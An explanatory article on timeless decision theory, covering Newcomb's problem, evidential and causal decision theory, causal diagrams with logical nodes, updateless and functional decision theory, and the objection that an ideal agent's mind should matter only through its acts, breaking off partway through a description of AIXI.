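# Timeless decision theory and the objection that an ideal agent's mind affects the world only through its actions

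## Newcomb's problem, the two older theories and causal diagrams

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of which option an agent should rationally choose, given her beliefs and desires. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky announced it online in 2009 and presented it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were determining the output of the computation her deliberation carries out, wherever that computation runs or someone predicts it. Most decision theorists find this extravagant. On the usual view, a choice determines only the chooser's action and its consequences. One standing objection to TDT is that an ideal agent's mind should affect the world only through the actions it leads to, and that contradictions follow if it affects the world in any other way.

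The dispute predates TDT and goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes to which two earlier theories of choice give opposite answers.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle at the Livermore laboratory, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all of this except what the forecast was.

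| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the table. Philosophers call this an argument from dominance: an act that does better in every possible state of the world is the act to choose. But in Yudkowsky's version, the agent has watched a thousand earlier games without a single wrong forecast, so every one-boxer she has seen left with a million dollars and every two-boxer with a thousand. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

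Dominance reasoning can mislead when an act changes the chances of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. To take this into account, decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if she performs the act.

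### Two readings of "if she performs the act"

The two older theories interpret that "if" differently. In evidential decision theory it concerns what the act would be evidence of, and in causal decision theory it concerns what the act would cause. The difference doesn't matter for the student, since studying is evidence that he will pass precisely because it helps him pass.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes "if" as evidence. The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done *a*, and weights each outcome *x* by its ordinary conditional probability:

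V(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

Causal decision theory (CDT) takes "if" as influence. The weight on *x* is the probability of *x* were she to bring *a* about, with everything that *a* does not affect left as it was:

U(a) = Σ P(x | do a) · u(x)

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and others proposed versions of CDT that define the causal weights differently but agree about Newcomb's problem. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

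Let a dollar count as one unit of utility, and let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for an agent who takes one box as for an agent who takes two. EDT then gives:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth more whenever R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. For other prizes, with *a* dollars in the transparent box and *B* possible dollars in the opaque one, MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives the threshold as (1 + a/B)/2.

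So the theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this and expects that many people would still take only one box.

EDT's case for one-boxing depends on a high chance of a full box given one-boxing and a low chance given two-boxing. A predictor can have a good overall record without meeting this condition. For example, if nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 90% of the time but never fills the box for anyone.

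For CDT, let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's act has no influence on that, so the same q goes into both lines:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of q, so a causal agent takes both boxes whether it is sure the opaque box is full or sure it is empty. The predictor's accuracy might lead the agent to assign a lower q, but it doesn't change the agent's choice.

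### Solomon's problem, with chewing gum

Newcomb's problem alone might lead someone to side with the people who end up with the money, but a second kind of case, Solomon's problem, supports the other side. It is named after a version by Gibbard and Harper in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Rulers who lack charisma often do such things and often lose their thrones, but their lack of charisma causes the revolts, and sending for the woman is only a symptom of it. In a more common version, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that version because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to answer from what they know about the world instead of from the puzzle.

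His substitute is chewing gum. A study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of other people. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the deaths accordingly:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

In each row the chewers do better. Gum protects the throat, and a test-tube experiment shows how: saliva from chewing kills the bacteria. Chewers die more often as a group only because the gene makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them want gum. (The figures from the first study do not quite fit the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90% and no mixture of 99% and 11% gets down to 10%. Nothing hangs on the slip.)

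Suppose that half the population carries CGTA, and that 95% of chewers carry it but only 5% of abstainers. If an evidential agent imagines learning that she chews, she must raise her probability of having the gene to 95%, which puts her risk of death at about 85%. If she imagines learning that she abstains, the risk is about 15%, so she abstains. A causal agent keeps her probability of having the gene at 50% under both options, since gum does not alter anyone's genes. She chews because she calculates a 48.5% risk of death if she does and 55% if she abstains.

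Nearly everyone sides with the causal agent here. The evidential agent gives up a real protection to avoid a bad sign, even though abstaining doesn't change her genes. EDT seems to go wrong because conditional probabilities reflect every correlation between act and outcome, including those due to past causes that her choice cannot affect.

### Causal diagrams

The two calculations for gum differ only in the probability of the gene. Pearl's causal diagrams specify exactly which probability belongs in each calculation, and both TDT and the arguments against it rely on these diagrams.

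A causal diagram has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Pearl about a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery.

season → rain → wet → slippery

season → sprinkler → wet

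Each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. For example, there is a 25% chance that the season is summer. In summer, there is an 80% chance of no rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on. With no rain and the sprinkler on, the pavement has a 99% chance of being wet, and a wet pavement has an 80% chance of being slippery. The probability of all five together is a little under 5%.

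Rain and the sprinkler are correlated, though neither causes the other, because the season affects both. Once someone knows the season, she learns nothing more about the rain from news about the sprinkler. Knowledge of the season "screens off" one from the other. Likewise, once she knows that the pavement is wet, she learns nothing more about its slipperiness from hearing that it rained.

Seeing a wet pavement is evidence of rain, but wetting it yourself with a bucket of water is not. To represent the bucket, Pearl deletes every arrow into "wet", sets that node to the chosen value and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. The season, the rain and the sprinkler keep their old probabilities, so of the other variables, only slipperiness changes probability. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has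 an equation that fixes its value from its causes, and an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. This is what "do" means in the formula for CDT, in which the agent treats her own act as an intervention.

In the gum case, arrows run from the gene to chewing and to abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses. Cutting the arrow into chewing returns the probability of having the gene to its rate in the population, but leaves the arrow for gum's protective effect on abscesses in place. In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky draws it for CDT, the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning is a common cause of the box's contents and her act. It affects the contents through the forecast, and the act through her state of mind at eight o'clock. Cutting the arrow into the act leaves no connection between the act and the box's contents.

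After the cut, the two problems look alike. In each, one option is a bad sign but does some good, and the agent's act cannot change the background fact. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the problems have the same structure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents the successor to TDT, shows the likeness by giving the smoking version the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 for the pleasure of smoking and $1,000,000 for escaping cancer. Nozick, a two-boxer with misgivings, had challenged one-boxers to find the difference between the cases that makes it right to follow dominance in one and not in the other. TDT is an attempt to meet this challenge, since an agent who follows TDT takes one box and chews the gum.

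Evidential theorists have their own way of getting the gum case right, but it shows how hard it is to combine chewing the gum with taking only one box. In what is called the "tickle defence", Ellery Eells argued that an agent's craving for gum already tells her that she may have the gene. The craving screens off her act from the gene, so chewing tells her nothing more about her genes and is good for her throat. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast, and she knows what they are, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both. Eells accepted that result. The defence also requires agents to know their own motives very well, and Lewis, among others, objected that a theory of choice should serve people who do not.

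Neal discusses a game-show version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and then even an evidential agent takes both. To avoid this, Neal requires when stating the problem that nothing the agent knows, apart from her choice, should change her estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right.

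### The ideal agent

In decision theory, an ideal agent reasons without limits or errors. She immediately sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so she is never unsure of the result of a long multiplication, and she always chooses an act with the highest expected utility. In ordinary models, she affects the world only through her choice of act.

The restriction is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. The rows of a payoff table list acts, and no column shows how the agent arrived at them. Sjölander states the restriction explicitly, as the assumption that changing the agent's decision theory while holding her act fixed does not change her utility. The assumption holds in his model of the smoking case because every path from the agent's theory to her utility passes through her act.

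The claim that an agent's mind affects the world only through its actions can fail in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, because a predictor might rely on eye movements or brain activity that her way of thinking affects. He then asks what would happen if a policy-maker could install one theory or another in a whole population. Suppose that CDT agents all take both boxes and EDT agents all take one. With Newcomb's prizes, the CDT population is richer only if installing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by less than one in a thousand. A committed two-boxer can accept this conclusion about which theory to spread and still take both boxes herself. But on Sjölander's account, the agent's mind affects her winnings through the forecast as well as through her action.

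## How timeless decision theory reaches a choice

A causal agent can draw an arrow from her own way of thinking to the predictor's forecast and still take both boxes, because she cuts the arrows leading into her act. A TDT agent also uses Pearl's diagrams and cuts arrows, but at a different node. Yudkowsky's argument for that node begins with a case in which nobody makes a choice.

### Two calculators

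Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who hasn't worked out the answer gives a 50% probability to the hundreds digit being odd on the Mongolian display, and the same for the Neptunian one. Because she knows that both machines work, she gives 50% to both digits being odd, 50% to both being even and almost nothing to a mismatch. If the displays were independent, like two coin tosses, she would give only 25% to both digits being odd. When the Mongolian display shows 669,186, she knows what the Neptunian display shows hours before a radio signal from Neptune could reach her.

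Correlations between distant things usually have a common cause. If someone writes the same number on two cards and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus, whoever reads one card learns what is on the other, because the same person wrote both. The calculators may likewise agree because the same factory made them. If so, inspecting them thoroughly should remove the correlation, since knowing a common cause's effects on each machine screens off the cause itself.

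Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works this out for a pair of machines with almost no shared history, a Mayan device of cords and pegs and an automated abacus in Song-dynasty China. Let s₁ and s₂ be the physical states of the two machines, o₁ and o₂ their displays, and c anything in the past that might have made the machines alike. Arrows run from c to each state and from each state to its display, so the diagram gives

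P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂) · P(s₁ | c) · P(s₂ | c) · P(c)

where the sum is over the possible values of c. The first two factors don't contain c, so they come out of the sum, and the rest adds up to P(s₁, s₂). Dividing by that leaves

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂)

According to this formula, someone who has fully inspected both machines but has not done the multiplication should treat the displays as independent. If she assigns 50% to each factor on the right, she should assign 25% to two odd digits. That is the wrong answer, and more physical detail can't correct it, because she already has all of it and lacks only the product of 678 × 987.

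Yudkowsky's remedy is to put the product itself in the diagram:

678 × 987 → Mongolian display

678 × 987 → Neptunian display

The new node is a logical node, which Altair defines as representing the diagram-maker's own uncertainty about a particular logical fact. The diagram-maker assigns a 50% probability to the digit at this node being odd. Both displays take their digit from this node, so the probability that both digits are odd is also 50%.

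The diagram gives each display its own node to allow for faults, since one machine might have a broken carrying mechanism. Suppose that each display shows the wrong kind of digit (odd for even, or even for odd) one time in a hundred. After seeing an odd digit in Mongolia, she is 99% sure that the true digit is odd, and about 98% sure that the display on Neptune shows an odd one (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01). The displays are also evidence about the product. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, considers three calculators working on 123 × 456, two of which show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086. Anyone would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third machine made an error, just as people infer a hidden cause from several symptoms.

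The direction of the arrows matters too. If a vandal on Neptune forces the display there to show 5, the product of 678 and 987 stays the same, and so does the display in Mongolia. Pearl's surgery gives that result when the arrow runs from the product to the display, because it cuts that arrow and changes nothing above it.

### What the node stands for

Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Long multiplication is an algorithm, a method that works on many inputs. "Long multiplication applied to 678 and 987" is a computation, because every input is fixed and there is exactly one output. Two machines that multiply different pairs of numbers share an algorithm, but you can't infer what one displays from what the other displays. A logical node always stands for the output of a computation, since an algorithm by itself has no output to be uncertain about.

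Ordinary electronics moves the pixels on Neptune, and Yudkowsky warns against treating the node as a ghostly cause acting on them. The diagram includes the node because the person drawing it hasn't finished a calculation. Someone who already knew the product could predict both displays without it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what computations and other logical objects ultimately are, and that they speak of such objects to keep the exposition simple. A reader who doubts that numbers exist can therefore still use the diagram.

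### The agent's own decision as a logical node

An agent who is still deliberating is like the person who has not done the sum. Even with a complete description of her own brain, or of her source code if she is a program, she won't know what she will choose until she has worked through her reasons. Her choice is the unknown output of a known computation. If a copy of her is thinking through the same problem elsewhere, or a predictor has already run the same computation, her act and the other result are both outputs of that computation, like the two displays.

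In her case, the computation includes everything that goes into the decision. Two followers of TDT with different desires, or different information about the payoffs, use the same algorithm but run different computations. A single agent also runs different computations with the same algorithm if she faces Newcomb's problem on Monday and some other problem on Tuesday.

Timeless decision theory tells her to treat the output of her computation as the thing she controls. Altair describes the procedure for a large diagram, and in outline it goes like this:

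1. Begin with an ordinary causal diagram of the situation.
2. Find the nodes whose values result from calculations, and group together those that result from the same one.
3. Give each group a logical node, with arrows to all the nodes in the group.
4. Find the logical node for the agent's own decision in this situation. This is now the decision node.
5. For each possible output, cut any arrows into the decision node, set it to that output, follow the arrows out of it and calculate the expected utility.
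6. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

The last two steps use the same expected-utility formula as the older theories. The theories differ in how they modify the diagram before calculating each outcome's probability given that some node takes the value *a*.

| Theory | Node that takes the value *a* | Arrows into that node |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | The physical act | Stay, so the act is evidence about its causes |
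| CDT | The physical act | Cut |
| TDT | The output of the agent's computation | Cut, while the arrows from it to the act, to copies and to predictions stay |

Altair describes the logical nodes as an addendum to CDT. Once they are added, a TDT agent analyses the diagram as a CDT agent would.

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and goes on to include every other instance or simulation of that computation. A three-sentence version adds the method. The agent first breaks her uncertainty down into a causal diagram with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. She then takes as given the starting state of her own decision computation, which screens off whatever made her the sort of agent she is, such as her genes and upbringing. Finally, she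 evaluates each option by surgery on the node for her computation's output.

The middle step keeps TDT from repeating EDT's mistake about the gum. The agent's upbringing may have shaped what she wants, and so what she will choose. But once she takes her wants as given, she learns nothing more about her upbringing from her choice. She still learns something about the output of any other system that performs the same computation, just as someone can learn about the Neptunian display from the Mongolian one even after the most thorough inspection.

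Neither Yudkowsky nor Altair turned this into a complete formal algorithm, in part because the procedure computes the output that it refers to. Someone also has to supply the causal diagram, as in CDT, and the probabilities for the logical nodes. Fifty per cent is an obvious figure for whether an unfamiliar digit is odd, but Altair lists as an open problem what probability a reasoner with limited time should give to an unproved conjecture, or to any other logical fact she hasn't worked out. Deciding where the logical nodes belong also takes judgment. In puzzles, the description usually makes their placement clear, so the theory gives definite answers.

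### Newcomb's problem with a copied agent

The link between the predictor and the agent is clearest when the predictor works by simulation. Suppose it copies an agent, Andy, runs the copy through the choice between the boxes, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone, all before Andy faces the real boxes.

Andy's computation → Andy's act → winnings

Andy's computation → the copy's act → opaque box → winnings

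Andy considers the outputs one at a time. If he sets the decision node to "one box", both arrows carry that value. The copy took one box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and Andy collects it. If he sets the node to "both", the copy took both, the opaque box is empty and he collects $1,000. So the computation returns "one box". The copy made its choice before Andy, but the output of the computation, like the product of 678 and 987, has no date, so no influence runs backwards in time.

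Few predictors could make a perfect copy. If the forecast instead matches the output of Andy's computation 90% of the time, whichever output that is, the expected payoff is $900,000 for setting the node to "one box" and $101,000 for setting it to "both".

EDT gives the same figures for such a predictor, because everything here that correlates with Andy's act and matters to his winnings depends on his computation. But the two methods can differ even in this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes can't evaluate the alternative, because a conditional probability isn't defined when the condition has probability zero. So she takes both boxes, and she would have taken one if she had started out certain that she would take one. A TDT agent sets a node and doesn't need this probability, so she can work out what would follow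 from an output that she is sure she won't produce.

A reader may still suspect that Andy will change his mind at the last moment. Having worked out that he takes one box, he is nearly certain that the million is there, and another $1,000 is in plain view. Why not take that as well? Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the same worry about FDT. To consider taking both boxes after all is to consider a different output of the whole computation, second thoughts included, and the forecast changes with it. There is no final stage of deliberation that happens outside the computation and that the predictor left out. (If there were, the predictor would not be 90% accurate about agents like him.)

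### The chewing gum

In the graph for the gum case, an arrow goes from the agent's computation to chewing, and another goes from chewing to abscesses. No arrow goes from her computation to CGTA, the gene that causes both the craving and the abscesses. Her genes may have influenced her desires, but they don't carry out her deliberation or contain a forecast of its outcome.

When she sets her output to "chew", then, the probability that she carries the gene stays where it was. If she thinks it is 50%, she reaches the same figures as the causal agent, and chews. Suppose instead that she has a strong craving and takes this as a sign of the gene, so that she puts the probability at 95%. The risks become

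chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%

abstain: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 11% ≈ 95%

Her craving is evidence that she has the gene, but she has the craving whether or not she chews. Whatever probability she assigns to having the gene, chewing lowers her risk, so she chews.

Altair has a case of the same form about *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that cats carry and that may make people fonder of cats. Let *s* be the small pleasure of adoring cats and *B* the large harm of the disease. An evidential agent adores cats only if

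s / B > P(ill | adores cats) − P(ill | does not)

The inequality may or may not hold. As Altair says, the trouble is that the choice depends on it at all. The agent's fondness for cats doesn't affect whether she is infected.

TDT answers Nozick's challenge by having the agent chew the gum and take only one box. Eells's tickle defence also has her chew, but it has her take both boxes. Knowing her own starting state screens off the gene, because the gene affects her choice only through that state. That knowledge doesn't screen off a copy's choice, just as knowing their circuits didn't make the calculators independent. An agent can know all her motives without having worked out what they lead to, and a predictor who has worked it out has a result that matches hers.

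How convincing this is depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor fully simulates Andy, it is hard to deny that the same computation runs twice. A forecaster who goes by age and nationality runs nothing like Andy's deliberation, so the forecast is closer to the gene than to the copy. The $900,000 therefore depends on the story including a predictor that succeeds by tracking the agent's reasoning.

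### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no way to communicate. Each cares only about her own winnings. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with these payoffs for the first player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

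This prisoner's dilemma has the same payoff table as Newcomb's problem, with the other player in the predictor's place. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so two agents who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1,000 each. If both had cooperated, they would have got $1 million each.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent in an identical room. An agent who follows TDT treats both acts as determined by the output of a single logical node. If the output is "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. Neither output leads to one player exploiting the other. She therefore cooperates, purely for the money.

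The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already defended cooperation along these lines in the 1980s, under the name "superrationality". He argued that players who know they are all equally rational can expect to reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. Altair names this idea as the inspiration for TDT. Hofstadter's argument assumes that all rational players think alike. TDT replaces that assumption with a narrower one, represented by an arrow from one computation to both acts, and the agent has to judge in each case whether the arrow belongs there.

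Exact copies are rare outside philosophy, so Altair also considers an opponent who might or might not use TDT. The diagram then has one logical node for the agent's own computation, with an arrow to her opponent's act as well as her own, and another node for whatever else the opponent might be running. Let *t* be the probability that the opponent runs the same computation as she does. Otherwise, the opponent's choice is independent of hers. Cooperating rather than defecting gains her $999,000 in the first case, where the two of them move together. In the second it costs her $1,000, whatever the opponent does. So she cooperates when

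t × 999,000 > (1 − t) × 1,000

which simplifies to t > 0.001. The low threshold comes from the lopsided prizes. If the four possible payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in place of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, cooperation gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, and she cooperates only when *t* is above one half.

When *t* is zero, the argument for cooperation disappears. An agent who follows TDT will defect against an opponent who always cooperates, taking the extra $1,000, and will also defect against one who always defects. TDT does not favor cooperation for its own sake, so its appeal as a theory that lets rational agents cooperate depends heavily on *t*. Two human strangers have different beliefs, moods and habits of thought, and it is far from clear whether their deliberations ever count as a single computation.

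### Three separate claims

Supporters often present TDT as a package, but it contains at least three claims, and the arguments for them are of different kinds:

1. Anyone who has not worked out every computation around her needs logical nodes in her causal diagram.
2. An agent should choose by setting the logical node for her own decision, and not the node for her physical act.
3. Agents who choose in this way would not wish to replace their decision rule with another, at least in problems where their payoff depends on the type of decision they make and not on the algorithm that leads to it.

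The calculators support the first claim well, but that claim concerns what to believe, and a person can accept it without accepting the second. Suppose a causal decision theorist faces her exact copy. She draws the logical node, agrees that the two acts will match, and confidently predicts that both players will defect. To choose, she cuts the arrow into her own act, finds that her copy's act doesn't change, and defects. Her beliefs are sound, but she denies that a correlation she can't causally exploit gives her a reason to act.

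She may in fact need the first claim to forecast her own winnings. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a two-boxer who uses Pearl's surgery to calculate what she expects to win. The surgery cuts the link between her act and the box, so she gives the million the same probability it has among players in general. If half of them find it, she puts her own chance at 50%, even though players who reason as she does almost always find the box empty. She can avoid this mistake by using one probability for forecasting and choosing by dominance, as a careful causal theorist would.

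TDT differs from CDT on the second claim, which the calculators alone cannot establish. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT's version by asking what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise. Nobody imagines that 6,288 + 1,048 might have one sum this week and another the next. They say an agent likewise should not imagine that her decision function gave one answer inside the predictor yesterday and will give a different one in her head today. The causal agent imagines such a mismatch when she supposes that her act changes while an accurate simulation of it does not.

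The timeless agent's hypotheticals also contain an impossibility. If her computation outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and there is no possible world in which that same computation outputs "both". Yet she has to reason about what would follow if it did. Statements of this kind are logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. But a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false is usually trying to find out whether it is, while an agent who knows herself well may already know which output is impossible and still have to say what it would lead to.

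The third claim concerns reflective consistency, and the evidence for it begins with what causal agents would want. Suppose a causal agent could make a binding promise in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and another to give up smoking in the lesion version of Solomon's problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she would make the first promise, because making it before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse the second, because no promise of hers can remove a lesion. If she could rewrite her own decision rule, she would therefore end up one-boxing and smoking, as TDT recommends from the start. But her new rule would fall short of TDT because it would cover only forecasts that her rewriting could still influence. If the predictor had made its forecast before she rewrote her rule, she would still take both boxes. Yudkowsky calls the result a crippled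 form of TDT.

Her wish to replace her original rule doesn't show that the rule was irrational. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may have reason to prevent her future self from doing what will then be rational.

The claim's restriction to certain problems is also necessary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same online discussions, showed this with an example in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. An organiser has programs that run TDT and cannot change themselves. You submit a program, the organiser shows its code to the TDT programs, and the programs play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each TDT program is equally likely to meet another TDT program or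 yours.

If you submit a program that runs CDT, it will defect. The others know this, but each of them still cooperates, because each expects 2.5 from cooperating (half of 5 plus half of 0) and only 1 from defecting. Your program therefore gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. So even a follower of TDT should submit CDT. If she had to play in person and could rewrite herself beforehand, she would give up TDT.

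Yudkowsky answered that the case lies outside the class of problems for which he had claimed consistency, because the other programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides. That is a fair reading of the original claim, but it makes the claim depend heavily on where the boundary of the class lies.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Two other formulations also involve choosing a computation's output but differ in the details. The first became known as updateless decision theory. Wei Dai (2009) put it together in *Towards a New Decision Theory* because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, and Yudkowsky then published his summary as a follow-up to that post.

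Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S at various points, perhaps inside a prediction. S has preferences about how the world-program runs. For each Y, it considers how the world-program would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the best expected result. If S is unsure which program the world is, it weighs several. The procedure uses no causal diagram. A "mathematical intuition" module, which Dai leaves as an open problem, supplies the probabilities for what each output would lead to.

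The larger change is that S never updates on what it observes. Dai illustrates this with a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. The coin lands heads. If the predictor is reliable, the two possible outputs for the input "heads" compare like this:

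give: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Dai's agent gives up the $100. An agent who follows TDT as Yudkowsky first described it starts instead from her current beliefs. She has seen the coin land heads, so she no longer counts the payment on tails and sees only a choice between $100 and nothing. She keeps her money, though before the toss she would gladly have bound herself to give it up. In more ordinary problems, Dai's method gives the same results as updating. When S has to predict the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, the outputs that score best on average are the usual conditional probabilities, one half for red on the first draw and four ninths for red after one red ball is gone.

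Functional decision theory returns to diagrams. In place of TDT's computation, Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a mathematical function that takes the agent's model of the world and her observations as input and gives an act as output. Let F be that function, x what she has observed and V the value of the outcome. With Pearl's "do" for setting a node, the causal and the functional agent choose the *a* that maximises, respectively,

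E(V | do(act = a), observed = x)

E(V | do(F(x) = a))

where E stands for the expected value. In the second line the observation does not appear as a condition. It determines which node she sets. A causal agent who learns something new revises the probabilities in her diagram, while a functional agent moves to a different node, the one for her function's output on the new input.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He judges correctly 99% of the time. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential agent sees a reason to pay. Drivers usually predict this and leave such agents behind. A functional agent sets the output of her function for the input "I have arrived", and the driver's earlier judgment depends on that output. If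 death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent who pays has an expected loss of about $11,000, and one who doesn't has an expected loss of $990,000, so the functional agent pays. Yudkowsky had listed the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, but it is less obvious how TDT solves it, since an agent who takes it as given that she has reached the city seems to have only the $1,000 at stake. FDT removes this doubt by treating the observation as an input to the function. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation, because choosing single acts and choosing policies can give different results when several agents are involved.

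In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, as the calculators do, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's result, the note depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither kind of dependence holds between their colours, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Arbital's encyclopedia page *Newcomb's Problem* calls theories of this family "logical decision theories" and gives them a common principle, to decide as though choosing the logical output of one's decision algorithm.

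Despite the change of vocabulary, an agent who follows FDT still has to be given the diagram. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

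## The objection that a mind should count only through its acts

Even if someone solved this problem and could supply the right diagram for every case, a critic could still say that an agent should not use the diagram to choose, because the only thing that should depend on her deliberation is the act it leads to. Yudkowsky calls this the categorical objection.

The critic argues that the purpose of deciding is to compare what the available acts would bring about, pick the best one and do it. A predictor that reacts to the deciding itself gives it a further effect, unrelated to that purpose. Such a predictor resembles one that pays people for believing that the sky is green. The purpose of belief is to match the world, so that people can act on it. Paying for a false belief would enrich people who are bad at weighing evidence, but nobody would rewrite the rules of evidence to suit them. The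 critic sees no better reason to rewrite the rules of choice because a predictor pays people who turn down $1,000.

The objection mixes a factual claim, a modelling claim and a claim about rationality. The factual claim is that real minds affect the world only through acts. This is false, because people blush, stutter and hesitate before they act, and others respond to these signs. The modelling claim is that a theory of ideal agents should leave out such effects, as a physicist might leave out friction. The claim about rationality is that an agent should disregard these effects when she chooses, even if she knows all about them. Two-boxers defend the claim about rationality, and can do so while giving up the other two.

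### The boundary in AIXI

In some models of ideal agents, the agent's mind can affect the world only through its actions. The best known is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

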